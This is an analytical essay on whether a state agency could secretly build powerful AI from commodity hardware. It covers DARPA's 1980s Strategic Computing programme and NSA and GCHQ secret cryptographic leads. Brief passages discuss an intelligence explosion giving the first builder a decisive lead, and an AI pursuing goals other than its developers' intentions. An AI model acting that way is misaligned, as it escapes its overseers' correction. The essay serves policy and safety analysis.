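# Could military or intelligence agencies quickly build a powerful AI from commodity hardware, and would they build it safely?

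## The argument and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies do most of the work towards it, with very little government oversight, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Since at least the early 2010s, however, some people who worry about AGI have expected a government agency to build it first.

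The argument runs roughly as follows. A military or intelligence agency has a large budget that it does not have to explain in public. It could buy thousands of commercially available computers, link them together, hire programmers and have a powerful AI before any company or university did. Its business is national advantage, so it would not share the concern for safety that some civilian researchers profess, and it would have little inclination to be careful with the first powerful AI. An agency that develops an AI system itself, instead of buying or adapting one, is a *state builder*. Its rivals, the companies and laboratories outside government, are *civilian developers*.

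### Seven premises

Put this way the argument sounds like one claim, but it needs seven separate things to be true:

1. The agency has enough money that it need not account for in public. The usual name for such spending, whose purpose and often amount are secret, is a *black budget*.
2. It can buy the hardware openly. The hardware in question is *commodity hardware*, computing equipment on the open market that nobody designed for one customer or one task.
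3. It can hire enough skilled people.
4. Researchers already know the method for building a powerful AI, or the agency can find it quickly.
5. The work can stay secret.
6. The agency cares less about safety than civilian developers do.
7. The aims of whoever builds the first powerful AI shape what follows.

Premises 1 to 4 concern speed, and this half of the argument fails if any of them is false. Money helps the agency more with getting hardware and hiring people than with finding a method that nobody has yet discovered.

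Premises 6 and 7 concern danger. The claim that the agency cares less about safety than civilian developers do could be wrong because the agency is more careful than people expect, or because the civilian developers are less careful. Secrecy matters to both halves of the argument. It protects a lead by keeping rivals from copying or stopping the work, and it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the work is safe.

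The speed and danger halves of the argument can each be true without the other. An agency might buy its computers, have a model within a year and test it more strictly than any company would. Another might have no regard for safety but still lack a model after ten years because it couldn't hire staff. A careless agency could still do harm if it wasn't the first to build a powerful AI, but premise 7 is about the first builder, so the danger half is much weaker if the speed half is false.

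### What it takes to train a model

Whether "buy thousands of computers and link them" is a sensible plan depends on what the computers would have to do. A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random. In a *training run*, developers feed the model batches of data, commonly text from which it must predict the next word. A program measures how wrong each prediction was and works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

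Researchers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the speed of a machine. For language models the standard rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of words or word-pieces in the data),

since each word-piece costs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Take a model of 100 billion weights and 2 trillion word-pieces of text, modest by present standards. It needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that a desktop computer manages 10¹² FLOP/s. Ten thousand desktops would then need nearly four years, if they lost no time at all in communicating. A GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel, can sustain something like 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a data centre, and ten thousand GPUs at that speed would finish in three and a half days.

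The desktops would lose a great deal of time exchanging data. A *cluster* is a group of computers networked to work on one task. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, all the machines must exchange and average their corrections before any can continue. For 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, the corrections come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second takes 27 minutes. At 4 million word-pieces a step, the run has 500,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take 25 years. A model of this size also would not fit into a desktop's memory. Engineers can cut the traffic, but delays on this scale are why a warehouse full of office machines is not a training cluster. However, GPUs and fast network equipment are also commodity hardware, since companies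 sell both on the open market. Premise 2 therefore still holds if the agency buys those instead of desktops.

To build a powerful AI, an agency needs data, a method and experienced staff as well as computing hardware. The dataset must be large, varied and reasonably clean. Somebody has to choose the design of the model, the mixture of data and the size of each correction during training, and developers publish only some of what they know about these choices. Staff must also deal with machines that break in the middle of a run, and they need experience to tell a run that is going badly from one that is merely slow.

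Estimates of the scale of computing involved have also risen sharply. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* said that any place with enough research talent and "modest computing resources" might develop AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites forecasts that by 2030 developers will be able to train models with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, even after allowing for limits on energy, data and chip manufacturing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes that if the cost of clusters and training runs grows to tens and hundreds of billions of dollars, start-ups, universities and open-source groups will drop out, leaving only the largest technology companies, national governments and an American-led project of allies. A secret agency would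 then have fewer rivals, but it would also need a sum that is much harder to hide.

Training of this kind makes a model good at whatever reduces its measured error, which may differ from what its developers want. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. To align a model, developers train it further on examples of good behaviour and on people's ratings of its answers, and they test it for failures. This takes people and computing time, and an agency in a hurry could skip much of it and still have a capable model.

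Researchers disagree about how much harm that would do. Fitzgerald and colleagues sort opinion into three camps. Some researchers think that even minor mistakes in an AGI's goals could be catastrophic. Others think developers can train safe goals with ordinary care. A third group dismisses the risk, believing either that AGI will never outsmart humanity or that it is too remote to merit attention. Premise 6 matters most if the first camp is right. Alignment would not remove all of the danger, since a perfectly aligned system does what its owner intends, and its owner may intend conquest or surveillance.

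### Where the argument came from

The idea behind premise 7 is older than the worry about agencies. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) give the usual account of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs become able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and progress then speeds up greatly as AIs design their successors. If this is right, a short lead could become impossible to close, and it matters a great deal who has it.

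At about the same time, the economist Robin Hanson was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that worked on safe AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The question was whether a single small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and Hanson doubted it. Some online commenters replied that his doubts did not apply to nation-states, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and keep secrets better than a start-up can. One of them supposed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for code-breaking and electronic surveillance, would simply keep a superintelligence to itself.

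*A singularity scenario*, posted before the American presidential election of November 2012 on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, is also about the NSA. Its author had read in *Wired* about a giant data centre that the agency was building in Utah. Most of the post sketches a novel in which devout Mormon computer scientists try to steer the NSA's AI towards their own values, an idea readers did not like. The author made a more serious argument in a follow-up comment, saying it could "hardly be in doubt" that the NSA was more likely than the Singularity Institute to create the first AGI. The author's reasons were that the NSA had billions of dollars and thousands of mathematicians with doctorates, and that its mission required it to stay ahead of everyone in code-breaking and data analysis. The author thought Google, IBM and the Russian security service were possible in theory,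 but believed the NSA was well ahead of them.

This evidence is thin. A small nonprofit is an easy rival to beat, and the author supports the much harder comparison with Google only by appealing to the agency's general reputation. The data centre was for storing and analysing intercepted material, which is a different job from training a model. The author worries about whose values the machine would have but does not claim that the NSA would be reckless, and so asserts premise 7 but not premise 6. In the author's more realistic version, a committee thinks in terms of American national security, perhaps with specialists in "implementation of the value system" on its staff.

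*Where would I hide a military AI project?*, a blog post of 7 July 2012, comes closer to the pure form of the argument. It describes a hypothetical senior NSA official who has read about Google's program for recognising cats. The official adds "a few hundred million a year" to an off-budget budget, builds a data centre and has an AI at the level of a mouse in six years. If the method is hard to find, there are ways of getting it from Google. The official acts partly out of a belief that somebody in China must be thinking the same thing. The post contains premises 1, 4 and 5, but its weak point is the budget, which would no longer be enough. *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check* reports a $9 billion request for chips for the NSA and the CIA to run AI tools on secret material.

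The fullest early treatment is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay by Brian Tomasik that he revised until 2016. He claims only "a decent chance" that governments will build AGI first. His main reason is that AGI threatens national security, so powerful militaries would not leave it in private hands indefinitely. He expects that the American armed forces would eventually seize the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless they had already overtaken it in secret. He allows for exceptions if the breakthrough comes unexpectedly, if the developers stay hidden, or if they move to a country where nobody can seize their work.

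Confiscation differs from the route in the original argument because a state that takes over a finished project doesn't need a black budget for hardware, recruits or its own method. Tomasik's reasoning may well show that a state would end up owning the first AGI without settling whether an agency could have built one from commodity hardware.

### Objections and replies

The objection raised most readily was that governments are slow, especially with software. One reader of *A singularity scenario* agreed that the NSA was the likely winner and raised only this objection. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik concedes that the US government as a whole is "fairly slow and incompetent" with computers, but he thinks some branches are at the cutting edge, including the NSA and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for funding advanced research. He points to the Manhattan Project, the Space Race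 and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as proof of what the government can do when it really tries. The government paid for ARPANET, but contractors and universities did most of the building, so it is good evidence that public money can produce new technology and rather weak evidence that an agency can do so with its own programmers. The Manhattan Project had to build whole industries before it could build a bomb, whereas an agency using commodity hardware would buy its parts.

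According to a participant in the 2011 discussion, Hanson also thought governments were too stupid to notice early AI and see that it was about to change everything. Others replied that some offices inside the NSA and other intelligence services exist to notice such things. They were less sure that senior officers would listen to their own specialists or that head office would approve the money. Official attention is no longer the obstacle, though approval and competence still might be. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* records that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

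The two sides argued longer about recruitment. Defenders said that governments are the richest organisations there are and can hire the smartest people. Sceptics answered that above a certain salary good programmers care more about their colleagues and the purpose of the work, and that many would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 from the state. Defenders replied that an agency could use contractors. Sceptics also doubted that an organisation outside the market could recognise talent, and defenders said it needs only some reliable way of finding out whether its people are doing a good job. Neither side had figures. The recruitment objection still seems the strongest of the three. It also bears on premise 4, because a good part of the method is in the heads of the people the agency would have to attract.

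Hanson and his critics also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson regarded the Manhattan Project as a wartime anomaly and noted that governments had failed to hold back encryption and supercomputers for long. His critics argued that the secret would not need to last, because four years separated the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, and four years would be ample in an intelligence explosion. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a later LessWrong post, adds that a secret organisation could read everything that open researchers publish and share nothing, so it would always be ahead of public knowledge, as agencies have been in cryptography. This assumes that the leading researchers keep publishing and that the secret group is good enough to improve on what it reads. Governments' chances of detecting one another's projects remain poorly understood, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size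 of the risk from secret AI projects and the means of finding them among its open research questions.

Premise 6 attracted less argument than its importance would suggest. Its supporters mostly reason from what such institutions are like. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, another LessWrong post, predicts that a government AGI project would ignore and suppress staff who warned of danger, because hierarchical bureaucracies do that, but it extends the point to any large organisation, including corporations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) asserts that when certain military and national security leaders discuss AGI behind closed doors, they ask how to get it first and not how to avoid its risks, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

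The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Tomasik quotes in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, offers a small piece of direct testimony. He discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy and asked whether the US military might try to prevent one. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power reached one first. In this account, they understood the danger but feared a rival more. If that is typical, premise 6 needs rewording, because an agency could care about safety as much as any company and still cut corners for fear of losing. The same fear can drive companies, and Tomasik thinks a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers who cannot coordinate.

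### What the surveys of AGI projects found

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) made the first attempt to list every active AGI project and found 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the search in 2020 with more sources and found 72. They also recoded the 45 earlier projects by their own rules, which makes the two lists roughly comparable.

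| | Baum's 2017 list, recoded | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 72 |
| With military connections | 10 (22%) | 9 (12.5%) |
| Active on safety | 13 (29%) | 18 (25%) |
| Acknowledge safety issues, no dedicated work | 4 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety concerns | 2 | 4 |
| No position found | 26 | 38 |

The count of military connections includes any project with military money or collaboration, even for work unrelated to AGI. Most of the nine projects counted in 2020 were university groups with basic research grants from funders such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Two were institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that had worked with a military medical academy. The earlier list had one project inside a defence agency, at Singapore's DSO National Laboratories. It appears to have ended when its leader left, which is a small illustration of premise 3. Fitzgerald and colleagues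 concluded that the public record showed no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

The survey excluded secret programmes, which would not be in the public record. It did find six projects that had been active in 2017 without being publicly visible, and its guess for 2020 was about the same number. The six were obscure ventures, several of them companies that had yet to launch a website, so they are weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could conceal. The survey also left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's large models, unless they said they were aiming at AGI. That now looks like the more serious limit, since it would have excluded a military laboratory that openly trained large models without stating AGI as its aim.

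The data on safety weaken the civilian side of premise 6 more than the military side. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that only a quarter of all projects in 2020 were active on safety, and that more than half had no discernible position. Only a minority of civilian developers showed concern for safety, although two of the four largest projects, OpenAI and DeepMind, were collaborating on safety research at the time. Many projects with military funding were academic, and academic projects tended to have no safety work. But Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute these projects' goals to the universities, not to the militaries that paid, so their data cannot show how safely an agency would build AI itself.

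## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, 1983–1993

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in the hope of achieving machine intelligence. It is the best-documented attempt by a military to buy machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account. DARPA commissioned the book and let Roland and Shiman see some of its files, but withdrew its funding before they finished. Although DARPA was not strictly a state builder, because it paid companies and universities to do the work, it chose the goal, drew up the plan and had far more money than any AI laboratory of the time.

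### Selling the programme to Congress

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped to design ARPANET. Kahn believed that three fields were ready for rapid progress: chips, AI software and parallel computers, which use many processors at once on the same problem. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. His stated reason was competition from Japan, where the government had announced a "Fifth Generation" project to build computers for AI and firms had already overtaken American ones in memory chips.

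Congress took the Japanese project more seriously than DARPA did. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, gave a House committee an alarming account of it. Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper still exploited the threat, "unabashedly" by his own later account, in private talks with members of Congress. One committee aide urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983. The West Point cadets whom Chalmers met seem to have sincerely feared a foreign rival, but the programme's leaders raised money using a fear they did not share.

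### A pyramid of technologies

Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. The bottom layer was shared services, such as computer networks and a facility that made experimental chips for researchers. Better chips would go into new parallel computers, the computers would run new AI software, and military applications would use that software. DARPA would pay for work on every layer at once and pass the results upwards.

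Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers and see what they made possible. Cooper wanted military products by set dates. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) notes that Congress had made concrete objectives and milestones a condition of the money. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had a colleague, the computer scientist Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around three applications: a robot vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. Kahn later supplied the timelines, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document.

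The targets were steep:

| | Level in 1983 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems (programs that apply if–then rules) | about 2,000 rules, applied at 50–100 a second | 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second |
| Computing for the vehicle's vision | 30–40 million instructions a second | 10–100 billion instructions a second |
| Signal processing | 10–50 million operations a second | 1 trillion operations a second by 1992 |

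DARPA admitted in a July 1983 draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". The final plan nevertheless set dates for these breakthroughs, and each layer of the pyramid depended on the one below it being ready on time.

### The parallel computers

This part of the programme went well. Stephen Squires, whom Kahn had hired from the NSA, paid for many competing designs and dropped the ones that stalled. He generally avoided machines that combined several untried technologies, because a fault in any of them could make the whole project fail.

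His great success was the Connection Machine. Danny Hillis, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had designed it because he wanted to build a machine that could think, and in 1983 he co-founded Thinking Machines to sell it. A conventional computer fetched data from its memory and worked on them a piece at a time, but Hillis gave each small block of memory its own very simple processor. A separate, ordinary computer broadcast one instruction at a time to all the processors, which carried it out together on their own data. To smooth a picture, for example, a programmer could assign one dot to each processor and have them all average their values with their neighbours' in a single step.

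DARPA paid $3 million for a prototype with about 16,000 processors, and Thinking Machines finished it in May 1985, six weeks early. The company completed a version with about 65,000 processors by the end of the year, also ahead of schedule. By 1994 it had sold about 150 machines of three successive models, at least 24 of them to DARPA. But the machines were hard to program, and many seem to have sat unused in laboratories for lack of software. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

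Other contractors had mixed results. BBN, a Massachusetts engineering firm, built a computer called the Butterfly, which linked as many as 128 Motorola 68000 chips. Apple would soon use the same chip in the Macintosh, so the Butterfly was the programme's closest match to the idea of linking commodity hardware. BBN then tried to build a much larger machine, the Monarch, from specially designed parts. The chip-making service was years late with the fine circuitry the Monarch needed, the project went over budget, and BBN abandoned it in 1989.

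At about the same time, the NSA was trying to build its own supercomputer, a closer parallel to the agency in the original argument than DARPA's programme. Project THOTH was meant to produce a machine with 1,000 times the performance of a Cray, the leading commercial supercomputer. The NSA took more than a year to specify the machine and another year to sign some of the contracts, while commercial technology overtook its plans. It cancelled the project in 1988 before building anything. Larry Tarbell, who managed THOTH for over two years, said the agency had built its own machines in the past and assumed it could do so again.

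In 1984 one adviser, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, dissented from parts of a Pentagon advisory report on the programme. He doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed, and he wanted the armed forces to promote powerful microcomputers. Roland and Shiman credit him with foreseeing an important line of development that DARPA missed. His advice supports premise 2, that an agency can buy its hardware openly, because much of the improvement in microcomputers was already coming from the market.

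### The search for a generic expert system

The AI layer relied on expert systems. To build one, programmers interview a human specialist and turn the specialist's knowledge into if-then rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chains the rules together to reach an answer. The method had worked in narrow fields, but it was laborious. MYCIN, a medical system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, the 30,000 rules in DARPA's target would have taken more than 1,200 person-years, and the next application would have needed a new set.

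DARPA therefore wanted a generic expert system, a single piece of software that could serve the vehicle, the pilot and the fleet once somebody had added the relevant knowledge. It contracted two specialist companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build it. Neither succeeded, and about four years into the programme Jack Schwartz, by then head of the computing office, moved to end both contracts.

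*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, attributes the failure to combinatorial explosion. If ten rules could apply at each step of an argument and the answer is ten steps away, a program that tries every chain has 10¹⁰ of them to search. Kahn hoped for computers a thousand times faster, but that would extend the search by only three steps, to 10¹³ chains. Experts do better because they know which chains are worth following, but nobody knew how to write that knowledge down in general form. Nor had anyone found a good way to connect the symbols in the rules to real sights and sounds.

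DARPA got the faster computers but not the generic expert system. *ARPA and SCI* quotes Roland and Shiman's conclusion that the enterprise was "impossible at current levels of experience and understanding". The teams working on the military applications had to use custom software for each task instead, and it was considerably less powerful and versatile than DARPA had planned.

### The vehicle, the pilot and the fleet

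The Autonomous Land Vehicle attracted the most attention. DARPA's planners wanted an unmanned scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, navigate by landmarks, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a three-and-a-half-year contract in the summer of 1984 for $10.6 million, with an option for another $6 million. It built an eight-wheeled box ten feet tall, with a video camera and a laser sensor. In a test that *Popular Science* described in October 1985, the vehicle drove itself about half a mile along a valley road in Colorado at three miles an hour (roughly 5 km/h).

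Doing this on a prepared road in good light was an achievement in 1985, but the speed was about a twelfth of what had been planned, and the vision software was fragile. It could find the edge of the road at noon but lose it in the evening, when the shadows had moved, and mud from another vehicle's wheels was enough to confuse it. Martin Marietta had met significant milestones by November 1987, yet DARPA had effectively abandoned the vehicle by the end of that year and formally cancelled it in April 1988. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white and would make an easy target, although it was only experimental.

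A contractor that must show a vehicle driving on a set date has a strong incentive to tune the software to the demonstration road. Roland and Shiman title one section of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", and *ARPA and SCI* describes endless adjustments that regularly made some of the vehicle's abilities worse. Such work transferred poorly to other uses. Salisbury reports that a vision system developed for driving could not be successfully adapted for manufacturing.

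The Pilot's Associate was to monitor the aircraft, advise on tactics and understand spoken requests, fast enough to be useful in combat. The Navy's battle-management system was to use some 20,000 rules to estimate the enemy's strength, propose and simulate attacks, and write the operational plan. Both depended heavily on expert systems that did not yet exist. The managers had to either design around promised technology or settle for what was on the market. In one case, DARPA's planners recommended the Butterfly for battle simulations before anyone had evaluated it.

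Salisbury finds that the programme had far greater success in speech and language than in vision or expert systems, and says that products of the speech and language work reached both military and commercial users. Kahn's goal was a program that could follow connected speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. *ARPA and SCI* credits the programme with the first useful speech recognisers, which relied on statistics. A statistical recogniser stores how likely each speech sound is to produce a given acoustic signal and how likely each word is to follow the words before it, then searches for the sentence that best accounts for the recording. Researchers estimate these probabilities from recordings and text instead of writing rules by hand. More data and faster computers therefore improve the results directly, so the method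 could make use of DARPA's hardware.

### Why the parts did not connect

Roland and Shiman give much of the blame to management. Kahn and Conway fought for control of the programme in 1984, and that November Cooper moved the applications into a separate office from the research they were meant to draw on. Conway, Cooper and Kahn left DARPA within about six months of each other in 1985. They left no one in charge of fitting the programme's layers together, and for more than a year the programme did not exist separately within the agency.

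The programme's aims also changed. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, thought the goal of generic AI too ambitious and turned the programme towards narrower military systems. Congress cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million soon after he arrived. By 1987 Squires wanted to build machines for scientific arithmetic, whereas Hillis had designed the Connection Machine for symbolic reasoning. The managers' plan for a second phase, which DARPA never released, listed machine intelligence under "software". According to Salisbury, the original AI goals had disappeared entirely by 1990.

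*ARPA and SCI* disputes the emphasis on people, arguing that the vehicles and expert systems failed because the problems were too hard for the methods and computers of the time, and that better managers would have made little difference. This seems mostly right. The same quarrelling agency produced working parallel computers and useful speech recognition, so poor management can't by itself explain why the generic expert system failed. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, which specialised in expert systems, could not build one either. The Japanese, with different managers and a different plan, also built faster machines without making them much more intelligent.

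Premise 4, that researchers already know the method or the agency can find it quickly, was therefore false in 1983. DARPA had the money, some of the best computer scientists in the country and, in time, much of the computing power it had asked for, yet nobody knew how to turn more computing into general ability. DARPA could pay people to look for a method, but it had tied most of the search to hand-written rules and to products with delivery dates.

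The computing power was adequate only for what the programme planned. Even at the programme's most ambitious target, a trillion operations a second, a machine would need about 38,000 years to train the modest language model in the earlier example. If Kahn had had one of the later learning methods that improve with more computing, he still could not have used it on anything like that scale.

### What the programme left behind

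Strategic Computing can also be judged more favourably, and *ARPA and SCI* makes a good case for parts of this view. Many later parallel computing designs go back to projects DARPA funded in the 1980s. DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, let students and researchers e-mail a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, although DARPA had started it before Strategic Computing. The programme's clumsy vehicles were forerunners of the robot cars in DARPA's later Grand Challenge races, which helped start the modern self-driving industry.

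The largest claim concerns DART, a program the American military used to plan logistics for the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that within a few months it had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years. Reis was defending his own agency's record, and as the review points out, his remark could equally mean that wars are expensive, that the old planning was very inefficient or that DARPA had never spent much on AI. Even so, DART quite plausibly saved a great deal of money. But it planned for only one kind of problem and was no nearer to general intelligence than the other custom software. The successes suggest that an agency can speed up work that engineers already roughly know how to do.

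### Who did the work, and who could see it

DARPA relied on outside staff from the beginning. Of the 39 research contracts in the first year, 16 went to industry, 15 to universities and 8 to government or private laboratories. This partly answers the recruitment objection, since good researchers were willing to take military money when they could stay where they were. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would have moved to a closed site and stopped publishing.

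A 1984 law also required DARPA to open most contracts to competition and limit its officials' contact with possible bidders. Paul Losleben, who managed chip research, recalled accomplishing less with twice his former budget because he could no longer work closely with the researchers. An agency with a secret budget might avoid some of these rules, so his experience may overstate the delays a secret programme would face.

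Most of the work was in the open. DARPA described its plans to Congress and advertised for contractors in a government newspaper, and Squires received 92 replies to a single notice in February 1984. Critics could therefore read the plans too. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new American group, objected that DARPA was preparing "killer robots" and asked how a machine would recognise civilians. Its members were also alarmed by Cooper's testimony on a separate programme, Reagan's proposed missile defence. Two senators asked him whether a president would have time to decide before an automatic system fired, and he dismissed the question as hypothetical. The critics knew of this exchange only because Cooper had to testify in public. It is slight evidence for premise 6, that agencies care less about safety, because it was a single irritable exchange about another programme.

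## The NSA and GCHQ: secret budgets and secret leads

DARPA worked largely in the open, but the argument about a secret AI project concerns agencies that publish almost nothing. People who expect such an agency to win often point to cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, where intelligence agencies are supposed to be decades ahead of academics. Insiders have confirmed two such leads. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had one, and the NSA shared the other with IBM.

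### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, either by meeting or by trusting a courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. The receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key private to unlock it.

James Ellis of GCHQ argued in January 1970 that people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) traces the idea to an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know what to subtract, and the caller would need no secret.

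Ellis had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, a variant of what is now called RSA. In RSA the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product and a second number, the public power. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the public power, divides by the product and sends the remainder. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33. With a public power of 3, the message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private power, in this case 7, and divides by 33, which leaves 4 again. Anybody who knows the two primes can work out the private power. Finding them is trivial for 33, but nobody has published a practical way of doing it on an ordinary computer for a product hundreds of digits long.

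In 1974 a third employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976, and the inventors of RSA announced it in 1977. GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years for the general idea, four for RSA and two for key agreement.

GCHQ said nothing about the work until December 1997. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* accepts its account only if the internal papers are "authentic and complete", which is reasonable caution when an agency is vouching for itself. But an American defence publication, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, now credits the three men with the secret work. GCHQ's director also later published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog.

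The agency was much slower to use the discovery than to make it. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that his colleagues were only then considering applications, and that many feared impostors would make the method unusable. By then academics had published both systems.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

The other, longer lead concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the American government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines half of the block with part of the secret key and passes the result through eight look-up tables.

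Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking such ciphers by comparing pairs of messages. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If *a* and *b* are the inputs from two messages and *k* is the key, then

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*.

The key cancels out, so an attacker who chooses both messages knows the difference between the inputs to the first round's tables without knowing the key. The tables make some output differences more likely than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example in which 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. The attacker predicts a likely chain of differences through all the rounds, has a great many pairs of messages encrypted, and looks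 for pairs whose final difference matches the prediction. The attacker can work out parts of the key from those pairs.

Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used differential cryptanalysis to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full cipher held up much better, and even an improved version of the attack needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes. Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, disclosed that the IBM team had known the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and published research took about sixteen years to catch up.

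It is less clear that the NSA held this lead. Coppersmith says that IBM's team knew the attack, but not whether the NSA, which advised on the design, already knew it too. The episode is good evidence that an agency can get a company to keep quiet, but weaker evidence that an agency can get ahead of civilians.

IBM was keeping one of the cipher's strengths secret, but many outsiders suspected it was hiding a trapdoor, and for years they had no way to tell. A secret AI project that took great care over safety would have the same trouble proving it.

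At least one former cryptographer has estimated that the NSA is usually 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. That is longer than the lead in either confirmed case, and he offered no documents to support his estimate.

### The NSA as a buyer of computers

The agency's reputation also rests on its machines. *General and Special-Purpose Computers* (Hogan, 1986), a classified history that the NSA released in 2010 with many passages removed, is the best inside account. It describes how the agency repeatedly paid industry to go beyond the state of the art, with mixed results.

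In 1951 the NSA's predecessor hired Raytheon, an American electronics company, to build a data-handling machine called NOMAD. The project fell behind schedule, and the NSA cancelled it in June 1954. Hogan judged it "too little, too late, and for too much money". Its successor, HARVEST, was adapted from IBM's STRETCH supercomputer and had a tape library that fetched cartridges automatically. The agency used it from 1962 to 1976. HARVEST was ahead of its time when IBM delivered it, but by the end large commercial computers were faster and more reliable.

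The NSA also sponsored research through its LIGHTNING programme, which paid IBM, RCA and Remington Rand Univac between 1958 and 1963 to look for circuits a thousand times faster than existing ones. The most exotic components produced little, and improved transistors overtook one of them, the tunnel diode. The useful results were instruments for measuring very fast circuits and some early thinking about cache memory, the small, fast store that every modern processor has. Hogan still considers LIGHTNING a success because it encouraged industry to continue the work.

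Hogan warned against advancing the technology for only one or a few machines, since development would probably take so long that the result would no longer be worth the money. The NSA also bought Cray's commercial supercomputers, but its reviewers blacked out nearly everything Hogan wrote about supercomputers. The remaining text suggests that the agency depended somewhat on the market. In the late 1970s, its scientific advisers urged it to prepare for a slowdown in commercial supercomputer development.

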